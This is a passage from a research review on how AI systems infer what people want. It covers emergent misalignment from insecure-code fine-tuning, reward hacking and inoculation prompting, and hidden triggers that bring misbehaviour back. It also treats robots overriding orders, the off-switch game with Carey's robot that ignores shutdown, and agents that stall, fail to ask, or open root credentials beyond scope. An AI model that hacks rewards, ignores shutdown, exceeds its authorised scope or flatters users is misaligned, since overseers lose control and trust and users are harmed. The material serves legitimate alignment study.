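| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and becomes a banker | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent knows what its mother would say but still walks over to ask, because her answer counts only once the agent hears it. In the second row, it avoids asking a question because the answer would be unfavorable. The process in the last row isn't riggable, since both parents are equally likely to say "banker". But the agent always asks the father, so it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree, which happens half the time. In those cases its true score is −0.3, which lowers its average to 2.45.

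These agents treat an answer as determining what they should want. If the parents were certain to agree, asking either one would only reveal something already true, and the agent would gain nothing by choosing which one to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call that kind of learning uninfluenceable. They illustrate the difference with an envelope containing a system's reward function. A system that has to maximise the reward somebody wrote there an hour ago can only find out what was written, whereas a system that has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward itself.

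Their remedy is to have the system maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on. The system could still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that about the reward it should maximise. The agent in the last column of the table uses the same method. That agent treats as correct whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her.

The method is hard to reconcile with a principal who changes her mind. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. Everitt and colleagues add that a system guided by what a person would have said may ignore a correction she actually makes. For example, an owner might not realize that she minds wheel marks until the robot has left some. She would never have mentioned them if the robot had stayed switched off, so the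 robot could disregard her complaint.

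## Do language models learn from what a training signal seems to mean?

The methods described so far give the system an explicit model of the person who sends the signals. Developers usually train language models without one. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log P(answer | prompt)

so that each example answer becomes more probable after its prompt. In reinforcement learning, they let the model write its own answers and make the ones that earn a high reward more probable. Neither procedure includes a term for what the trainer wanted. If training simply strengthened whatever behaviour the examples contain, the same answers would teach the same lesson whatever request came before them. Several experiments since 2025 have found that they don't.

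### The same code, requested for a class

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the trained models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. Other harmful data can have the same effect. In *ContextLift* (2026), which used datasets about security, law and medicine, 34–38% of the trained models' answers were misaligned even when the prompt didn't refer to the subject of the training data.

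Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control had the same answers as the original dataset, the difference in behavior must come from the requests. The researchers suggested that an assistant that writes insecure code when a user asks for it need not have bad intentions.

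Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the educational experiment with GPT-4.1. The trained models again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under either condition. The educational request had therefore partly confined GPT-4.1's bad behaviour to messages like those in training. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

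### Permission to cheat

Developers face a similar problem when they reward a model for code that passes tests. The model may learn reward hacking, for instance by writing code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning became misaligned in other ways too. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%. When the model was told not to cheat, it took longer to learn to cheat but ended up more misaligned.

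This looks like a system that learns from what its reward seems to mean. Cheating against orders suggests something worse about a model than cheating with permission, which is a kind of obedience. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended telling models the truth about their training, including that cheating is to be expected in badly designed tasks and is compatible with behaving well otherwise. But in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so an instruction that invites cheating can also lead it to try cheating more often.

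### Asking for what nobody wants

Two groups developed the general technique independently and then agreed on a name for it, so their papers share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Both groups start with examples that teach a wanted and an unwanted behaviour at once. They add an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave the answers unchanged. After fine-tuning the model as usual, they remove the instruction and test what the model has learned.

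In their toy case, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on short maths problems with correct answers, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They then gave the models ordinary English requests.

| Instruction added during training | How the model answers later |
|---|---|
| None | In Spanish and in capitals |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | In English, often in capitals |
| "You always capitalize your responses" | In Spanish, almost never in capitals |

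The technique also works when the two behaviours appear in different examples. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half were in French. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues then added a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", while training models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. The answers in the third dataset were harmless and expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on them without the instruction had also made models misaligned.

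Wichers and colleagues looked at whether models could still learn useful skills from flawed data.

| Training examples | Instruction added during training | Effect compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Write code that works only on that test | More correct solutions and less hard-coding |
| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always goes with a high score | Score reviews that mention ambiance higher | Best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern |
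| Maths problems in which the user's answer is always right | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Less harassment and slightly more persuasive replies |

In the first setting, every training example was a hard-coded solution. With two of the four instructions, training still made the model better at writing correct code. Wichers and colleagues think it learned syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without learning to cheat. The method was sensitive to wording, though. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

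### Three explanations

The technique could work because the prompt changes what the behaviour implies about the people or character behind it. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security flaw into code 80% of the time and a well-meaning one 4% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 20. If the user has asked for flawed code and both assistants would supply it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, but its effect might be similar. Tan and colleagues suggest that models learn an apparent malicious intent from the data, and that the added instruction provides another explanation for the behaviour. In another version of this account, the model learns about the trainer's intent. If the instruction asks for cheating and training rewards it, the model learns that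 trainers want it to do as they say.

The second explanation, which doesn't involve intent, is that training has little left to change if the instruction already makes the model cheat. Suppose a model chooses between an honest answer and a cheating one, and the training example shows the cheating one. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward cheating with strength 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability of cheating. If *p* is 0.05 without the instruction, the push is 0.95. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. A smaller push may change the model less in general.

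The third explanation is that the model learns the behaviour but shows it only when the added text is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a post with experiments on this question, calls this conditionalization.

| Explanation | Prompts that should work | What should happen if the prompt returns |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt changes what the behaviour shows | Those that give an innocent account of it | The model does as the prompt asks and nothing worse |
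| The prompt already produces the behaviour | Those that produce it before training starts | The model behaves much as it did before training |
| The behaviour attaches to the prompt | Any fixed text, relevant or not | The behaviour returns, perhaps with similar prompts too |

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the results described so far don't distinguish between the first two. A request for insecure code gives the model an innocent reason to write it, but also makes the model much more likely to write it. Likewise, an order not to cheat makes cheating look worse, but also makes it less likely, so training that rewards a cheating answer has to change the model more.

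### Which prompts work

Tan and colleagues tried four prompts on the insecure code data. A general prompt about malice and a specific one about code that often has a subtle error both worked. The other two had no effect: a placebo that closely resembled the specific prompt but mentioned only that users often ask for code, and a meaningless string of characters. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" were far less effective than requests to cheat. If any fixed text could capture the behaviour, the placebo, the meaningless string and the unrelated instructions should have worked too.

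Irrelevant prompts did weaken learned behaviours in some other settings. The conditionalization post repeated seven experiments from the two papers, adding irrelevant roles and facts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", to the training prompts. In most of the experiments, these prompts weakened at least one of the learned behaviours. One of them significantly reduced misalignment from insecure code, while the prompt about malice did not. Using one neutral system prompt in training and a different one in testing also reduced misalignment. In the Spanish case, however, irrelevant prompts made the behaviours spread more.

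The post also varied the wording of the inoculation prompt, using up to thousands of versions, so that the model had no fixed text to learn from. This usually restored some of the wanted behaviour that a fixed prompt had suppressed, but it often restored much of the unwanted behaviour too. These results mostly come from single training runs on small models, so individual comparisons may be unreliable. The post concludes that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the behaviour the prompt describes, but that attachment to the prompt can account for a substantial part of the measured effect.

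The second explanation predicts that the best prompts are those that already produce the unwanted behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt did this and how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the maths problems and one of the two coding models. The other coding model had never learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts made it cheat. Some of them protected it anyway, which the second explanation alone can't account for.

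Tan and colleagues also tested this by creating an association the model couldn't have had before. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish whenever its prompt included "You are Bob", and in capitals whenever it included "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. In this second training, "You are Bob" worked about as well at preventing a general habit of answering in Spanish as an outright instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well at preventing a habit of answering in capitals. The name Bob contains no information about what the trainer wants or why, so its effect presumably comes from the behaviour the model had learned to associate with it.

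### Inoculation without words

Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, which they trained to produce only the unwanted behaviour. They attached it to the model and froze it, trained a second adapter on the mixed data, and then discarded the first. On average across nine experiments, this family of methods gave the best observed trade-offs between keeping the wanted behaviour and suppressing the unwanted one, but the uncertainty was too large to establish how much better it was than prompting.

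Three of the experiments used behaviour that a prompt couldn't produce. In one, the researchers trained a model on French written in a cipher that shifted each letter according to its position in the word, and they wanted it to learn the French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the model use a cipher it had never learned, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning this one. With the adapters, models learned some ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though that training included no unencoded French. Prompting also failed against hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to produce on request, and did poorly with a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The adapters worked well in all three cases.

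An adapter makes the unwanted behaviour more probable without giving permission or a reason for it. Riché and colleagues found that training with an adapter started at a lower loss, as the second explanation predicts. A defender of the first explanation could correctly reply that the adapter accounts for the bad behaviour in the data just as a prompt does, but on this view the result doesn't depend on anything the trainer meant.

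### A theory that its author gave up

Wichers and colleagues also added their requests for cheating to clean data. The prompt asked for code that would work only on the given test, but the example answer was a general solution. If models learned from the match between instructions and rewards, this training should have taught them to disregard their instructions. The researchers found no significant drop in task performance. When they tested instruction following separately, they found no harm after training on the coding data but some after training on the Reddit data.

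Readers asked about this under *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, and a project member replied with a new explanation. The original theory was that the technique kept the model obedient by making the instructions agree with the behaviour that training reinforced. The project member now thought it worked mainly by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training didn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

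The comment distinguishes two meanings of reward hacking. A model may act against what its user or developer intends, or it may imitate a familiar character, an AI that routinely cheats on tests, without any view about what anyone intends. The project member's best guess was that inoculation mostly reduces the second kind. This explains the result with clean data, since training pushes the model towards better behaviour when the prompt makes it behave worse than its examples. The project member's guess was also disappointing, because inoculation would have been more useful if it had worked on the first kind. A developer could then have told a well-behaved model once to play along with whatever training rewarded, and expected it to remain well behaved underneath.

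Another reader proposed instructing the model to obtain reward by any means possible, including unintended ones. The reply was that general instructions like this had worked less well than specific ones. Current models may not know enough about their training to work out what the instruction implies. If so, they don't show the unwanted behaviour at the start and have to learn it during training. A developer therefore needs to know in advance which behaviour to ask for.

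### What brings the behaviour back

If a model understood its instruction as a special request, it should behave badly only when someone makes the same request. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant, then tested it with other system prompts. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant" both produced substantial misalignment. Neither prompt had this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

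The researchers found an even clearer mismatch with a dataset whose answers implicitly matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Models trained without inoculation gave his name as their own 31% of the time when a question used the distinctive format from training. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, four of these never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to make the claim again at substantial rates, though it means the opposite.

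Any sensible reading of the trainer's wishes would treat those two prompts differently. They share most of their words, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that shared wording only partly explains why the behaviour returns. A prompt is more likely to bring it back when it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produced.

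A model can learn to tie a behaviour to a context even without an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, up to 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing, but the model trained on 90% insecure code did so 25% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python strings.

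These experiments trained models on answers written by another model or taken from existing data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which the prompt has already made likely, so the second explanation predicts less change. To approximate reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, then trained it on its own answers. They kept only answers with no words beginning with "a", so that the model had something to learn. The trained model showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

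So the second explanation seems right about how much a model changes, and the third about where the change ends up. Any behaviour that training teaches has to end up somewhere, and the prompt is the most reliable clue to when it will be rewarded. Riché and colleagues' results also fit, since their simplest adapter left far fewer and weaker triggers than prompting did. But nearly all this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning over long tasks, where models reason about their situation before they act, an accurate account of what the trainer wants might matter more.

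Developers can also act directly on the attachment between a behaviour and its context. In *ContextLift*, mixing general safety examples into the harmful data reduced misalignment to 1.9–5.6% on prompts with no cue. Adding one sentence that hinted at the subject of the harmful data raised it again to 18.9–58.2%. Replacing half of the safety examples with copies altered by the paper's method lowered these rates to 2.6–12.8%. Over 90% of the model's answers within the harmful subject remained misaligned, so the method narrowed the context in which the behaviour appeared without removing the behaviour itself.

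### Knowing what is wanted and doing it

A model that can work out what its user wants may still not act on it, because training strengthens behaviour whether or not the model would describe it as wanted. Wichers and colleagues trained models on the flawed data with ordinary prompts and stated the real aim only at the test, for example by asking for a general solution to the coding problem. In the coding setting, this worked less well than every inoculation prompt they tried. In the maths setting, they tried seven ways of warning the model that the user might be wrong, and the best reduced agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

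The intention was stated plainly, but the models still mostly did what they had been rewarded for. This shows that stating the intention isn't enough, though the models may not have understood it. The model in the maths setting was small and may have failed to connect the warning with the answer in front of it.

The trivia experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can know something without acting on it. The answers that Dubiński and colleagues discarded included wrong ones with a disclaimer or a hint that the mistake was deliberate. A model that labels its answer as wrong has some grasp of the truth, though here it gave the false answer because it was instructed to. A model that had learned the same habit from its rewards could describe the shortcut just as accurately and still take it. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with a hidden trigger agreed that their behaviour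 depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message, and being able to report this dependence evidently hadn't removed it.

A model can also stop doing the wrong thing without starting to do the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test so that models couldn't pass it by a shortcut. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false answer, which is closely related to the flattery that ChatGPT learned from users' approval. The paper tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions. When placed after the user's message, the prompts reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points.

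But in every condition, the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time. Some refused the task or gave no usable answer. Others appeared to disagree but kept the user's false answer or reasoning. The models had only become less likely to agree, whereas a model that had inferred what the trainer wanted from a maths tutor would have rejected the user's answer and supplied the right one.

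## When should a system follow the words, follow its own reading, or ask?

A system that estimates what its principal wants will sometimes conclude that she has given the wrong order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples involving a self-driving car. The car should certainly let its owner take over if she tries to do so because it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't give up control if a child turns on manual mode by accident. In less urgent cases, a system can ask what the person meant, though this takes up her time.

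### When disobedience pays

Milli and colleagues use a kind of assistance game in which the person orders an action at each step, sometimes by mistake, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The paper measures what she gains from the robot's independence as the autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[*r*(what the robot does) − *r*(what she ordered)]

For a robot that always obeys, this is zero.

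Suppose a robot crosses the house once a day, and its owner tells it to go through the hall or over the carpet. The same route is better every day. The robot starts with no idea which route that is, but knows that its owner names the better one 80% of the time. She has said "hall" on nine days, and today she says "carpet". Each "hall" multiplied the odds on the hall by 4, and today's order divides them by 4. That leaves odds of about 65,000 to 1 on the hall, so the robot goes that way. If the right route is worth 1 point and the wrong one nothing, this robot will soon average nearly 1 point a day, while one that always obeys averages 0.8.

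Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and that always obeying is best only if the person never makes mistakes. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more from its independence but takes longer to learn from her orders.

Now suppose the owner said "carpet" today because her father is asleep in a room off the hall. If the robot has no feature for noise, it will treat her order as another slip and wake him. In the paper's simulations, robots that lacked some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots given irrelevant extra features became more obedient and still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure what the person cares about should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

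Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers the reward function. A robot that picks the reward function under which the orders so far are most probable, without using a prior, will obey the first order it receives if at least one reward function it can represent would justify that order. It also acts the same way if its value for β is wrong, because the error only rescales its estimates. A robot that uses the full posterior has neither guarantee. But even the first robot can't follow an order that no reward function it can represent would justify. For example, if it can represent only a liking for louder or quieter music, it will never obey an order to play at medium volume.

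Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now. Another reason for caution is that their proofs assume a person's wants never change, and their simulated people make random mistakes. A robot can average out random mistakes, but a real owner who says "carpet" after nine days of "hall" may have changed her mind.

### Leaving the off switch alone

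Disobedience is most worrying when the order is to shut down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. The robot has a plan but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait, so that she can switch it off if she objects. Its incentive to wait is

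E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the plan and π(U) is the probability that she lets a plan of that value go ahead.

A perfectly rational person allows good plans and stops bad ones. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse for the robot than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The argument requires the robot to believe that her decision depends on the plan's value, so it gives the robot no reason to accept being switched off by lightning.

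Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20, and the person makes the wrong decision equally often for both.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 97% | 9.1 | 9.7 | 5.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is nearly certain will defer only to someone who almost never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that sometimes it is right not to defer, since a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot, by contrast, has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be useful.

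Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the argument fails if the robot is wrong about what it should be uncertain about. In his example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, a safe plan is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it values the risky plan at either 2 or 54. Either value is higher than those of the other two options, so this robot carries out the risky plan even if the person orders it to shut down or says anything else. The plan is bad half the time, so 5% of games lose 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game can gain more than 2, so the person can expect a loss however she plays.

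The faulty robot is uncertain about what the person wants, but continuing is best under every possibility it considers. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one, which gives her an average score of 0.9. This works only if the robot can't avoid the point where the switch takes effect. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this, because even if the reward exactly equals what it expects to lose, it will still avoid the switch when doing so brings a slight benefit.

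*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will obey shutdown orders under certain conditions, including that the person never orders an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what she has observed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey does. The answer can depend on the order. An owner benefits when the robot works out what she meant despite her slip about the carpet. But she needs an off switch most when the robot has misunderstood her, so the switch shouldn't depend on the robot's understanding.

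### What a question is worth

An off switch lets the person reject a plan, but if the robot asks her what she wants, it may also learn what to do instead. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, say that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it. A question interrupts the user, delays the work and, if there are too many, reduces her trust. The rule is to ask if

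E[value of the best action after hearing the answer] − value of the best action now > cost of asking

Suppose a request has two possible readings. Acting on the right one scores 10 points, acting on the wrong one scores −20, and asking a question subtracts 1. A system that is 80% confident in one reading can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points, if it acts on that reading. If it asks first and gets a correct answer, it scores 10 − 1, or 9. Acting without asking is better only when the system's confidence exceeds about 97%.

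| What happens after a wrong guess | Acting at 80% confidence | Asking | Acting is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage worth −20 | 4 | 9 | 97% |
| Nothing gained or lost | 8 | 9 | 90% |
| The system undoes it and does the right thing, for a total of 8 | 9.6 | 9 | 50% |

In the last row, the system should try the more likely reading. This is why a writing assistant can reasonably write a draft without asking about tone, while an agent about to delete files should check which ones the user meant.

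An answer is valuable only if it could change what the system does. Suppose the person's answers are right only 90% of the time. If the system is 80% confident in its first reading, asking is still worth 6 after subtracting the penalty for asking, while acting without asking is worth 4. But if it is 95% confident, it would keep its first reading even if she named the other one, so there would be no point in asking.

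Carey's objection applies here too. A system that is 98% sure of its reading, but right only 80% of the time, will never ask. It will average 4 points per request, when it could have averaged 9 by asking.

### What agents do with incomplete requests

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how current language-model agents handle ambiguous or incomplete requests. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions are ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete version asks for a line count, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with a missing goal only names the file.

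The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that assembles a model's context and manages its tool use. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task within the intended constraints.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
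| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. In one run, an agent that had to set up a shared directory inspected the policy, asked which permissions the user wanted and changed nothing. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the average result for the complete version. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints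 were missing. The estimate assumes that each question would have given the agent all the information it needed.

By the rule for asking, the agents asked too rarely about goals. Success on tasks with an ambiguous goal was about 50 percentage points lower than on complete tasks, so an answer that restored the goal could be worth around half the value of the task. The agents asked in only 13.2% of these runs. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness without a stated goal, it kept to the constraints but left the task unfinished in 112 of 141 runs. It had asked a question in only 55 of those 112, so waiting for an answer can't explain the other 57.

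The agents asked least about constraints, probably because nothing stopped them from finishing without an answer. In one task, an agent creating a storage bucket opened the account profile and a file of root credentials in all three runs without stated constraints, and in none of the runs with them. A careful colleague would probably have left the credentials alone without being told. But the zero in the last row partly reflects the design of the test, which judged agents by rules they had never seen and offered them tools that broke those rules. In one task with ambiguous constraints, the list of materials described sensitive files as relevant to validation.

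How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so a model's tendency to ask isn't a fixed trait. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete or ambiguous runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models on complete tasks and the two worst on incomplete or ambiguous ones. A high score on complete instructions is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle the requests people actually make.

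### Agents that get an answer

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues removed one or two pieces of information from long tasks, such as fixing bugs in large software projects, and produced 285 incomplete versions. They ran agents on these to find out which omissions mattered, then let the agents question a simulated user, a language model given the missing information. In the table, success means that at least one of three attempts worked.

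| Tasks | Model | Runs in which it asked | Success without a user | Success with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using many tools (MCP-Atlas) | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

On the tool tasks, the models had succeeded 87–100% of the time with complete instructions, so the answers restored much of the loss but not all. GPT-5.2 gained a lot by asking often, but gained less per question than the other models on those tasks. A language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs where it asked any questions. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked questions on the software tasks and still did well without a user, perhaps because an agent can sometimes find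 missing details in the code.

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents consider the burden of asking by telling Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. When told the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions across 300 runs and made 25.6 percentage points more partial progress than it did without a user. With no special information about the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and gained 16.7. Going from 124 to 186 questions therefore added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. The model evidently dropped many of its less useful questions when the user seemed less available, though it dropped some useful ones too.

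Agents are also more likely to notice missing information when it is left out entirely than when it is stated vaguely. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a complete omission could prompt them to ask. The agents in *AM-BENCH* likewise asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. Ambiguity is harder to detect because the agent already has a reading that seems to work.

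The models in *LHAW* date from late 2025, so newer ones may ask better questions. The simulated user always knew the answer and lost nothing by giving it. Pu and colleagues measured the benefit of questions but didn't put a value on the user's time, so their results can't show how many questions would have been best.

### Developers' rules for interpretation

Developers also give their models written guidance on how to interpret requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, if a user asks it to correct a misspelt name in one paragraph, ignoring the same misspelling in the next paragraph would be too literal, while rewriting both paragraphs would be too liberal. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, the rules for its models address both the letter and the spirit of instructions,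 including how to fill in details a request leaves out while controlling side effects.

Both companies therefore reject purely literal reading, but OpenAI places more emphasis on what the user has authorised. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025. The first limits an agent to what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including subgoals and costs, much as a written scope of work limits a consultant. The second tells agents to prefer reversible actions, minimise disruption, and disclose any irreversible actions.

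Reversibility matters so much in these rules because it affects the value of asking a question. An agent that can undo its mistakes can act on its best guess more often without risking much. An August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, if a user asks for help with a refund deadline that doesn't exist, following her words exactly would leave her mistake uncorrected.

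### Staying within scope

Because agreement can be implicit, an agent still has to infer what it may do. If it wrongly infers that something is off limits, the user gets less help but can easily correct the mistake. If it wrongly infers permission, it may do damage before the user finds out. An agent should therefore need stronger evidence to widen its scope than to narrow it, and asking is most useful just before an action that the user might not have authorised.

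When an agent exceeds its scope, it may have misunderstood the limits or disregarded them. Clearer instructions or a well-timed question would help only if it misunderstood. In *AM-BENCH*, most violations seem better explained by misunderstanding, since the agents kept to the constraints 98.7% of the time when the instructions were complete.

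## Can a system learn what a person's signals mean?

When an agent asks a question, it still has to interpret the answer. In most of the methods described so far, the designer tells the system what kind of signal it is receiving, for instance that one button expresses approval. In *An intriguing AI paradigm* (2019), Grizou asks whether someone who knew neither chess nor French could learn chess from a teacher who spoke only French. The learner needs to understand the instructions to learn the task, but needs to know the task to work out what the instructions mean.

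Engineers usually avoid this problem with a calibration session, in which they tell the person what to aim for and record the signals she gives. Grizou's method instead assumes that she has one goal and always uses the same signal to mean the same thing. For each possible goal, the system works out which of its actions would have been right or wrong and labels her signals accordingly. It then chooses the goal that makes the meanings of her signals most consistent.

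### Two rooms and two buttons

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with the kitchen at one end and the study at the other. Its owner wants it in one of the two rooms. She has a square button and a round one, and uses one for "right" and the other for "wrong", but the robot doesn't know which is which.

| What the robot does | Button she presses | If she wants the kitchen | If she wants the study |
|---|---|---|---|
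| Moves towards the kitchen | Square | Right | Wrong |
| Moves towards the study | Round | Wrong | Right |
| Announces, halfway along, that it has arrived | Round | Wrong | Wrong |

After two steps, the robot still has no information about her goal. Either she wants the kitchen and square means "right", or she wants the study and square means "wrong". Moving back and forth for longer wouldn't help, because every move that is right for one room is wrong for the other.

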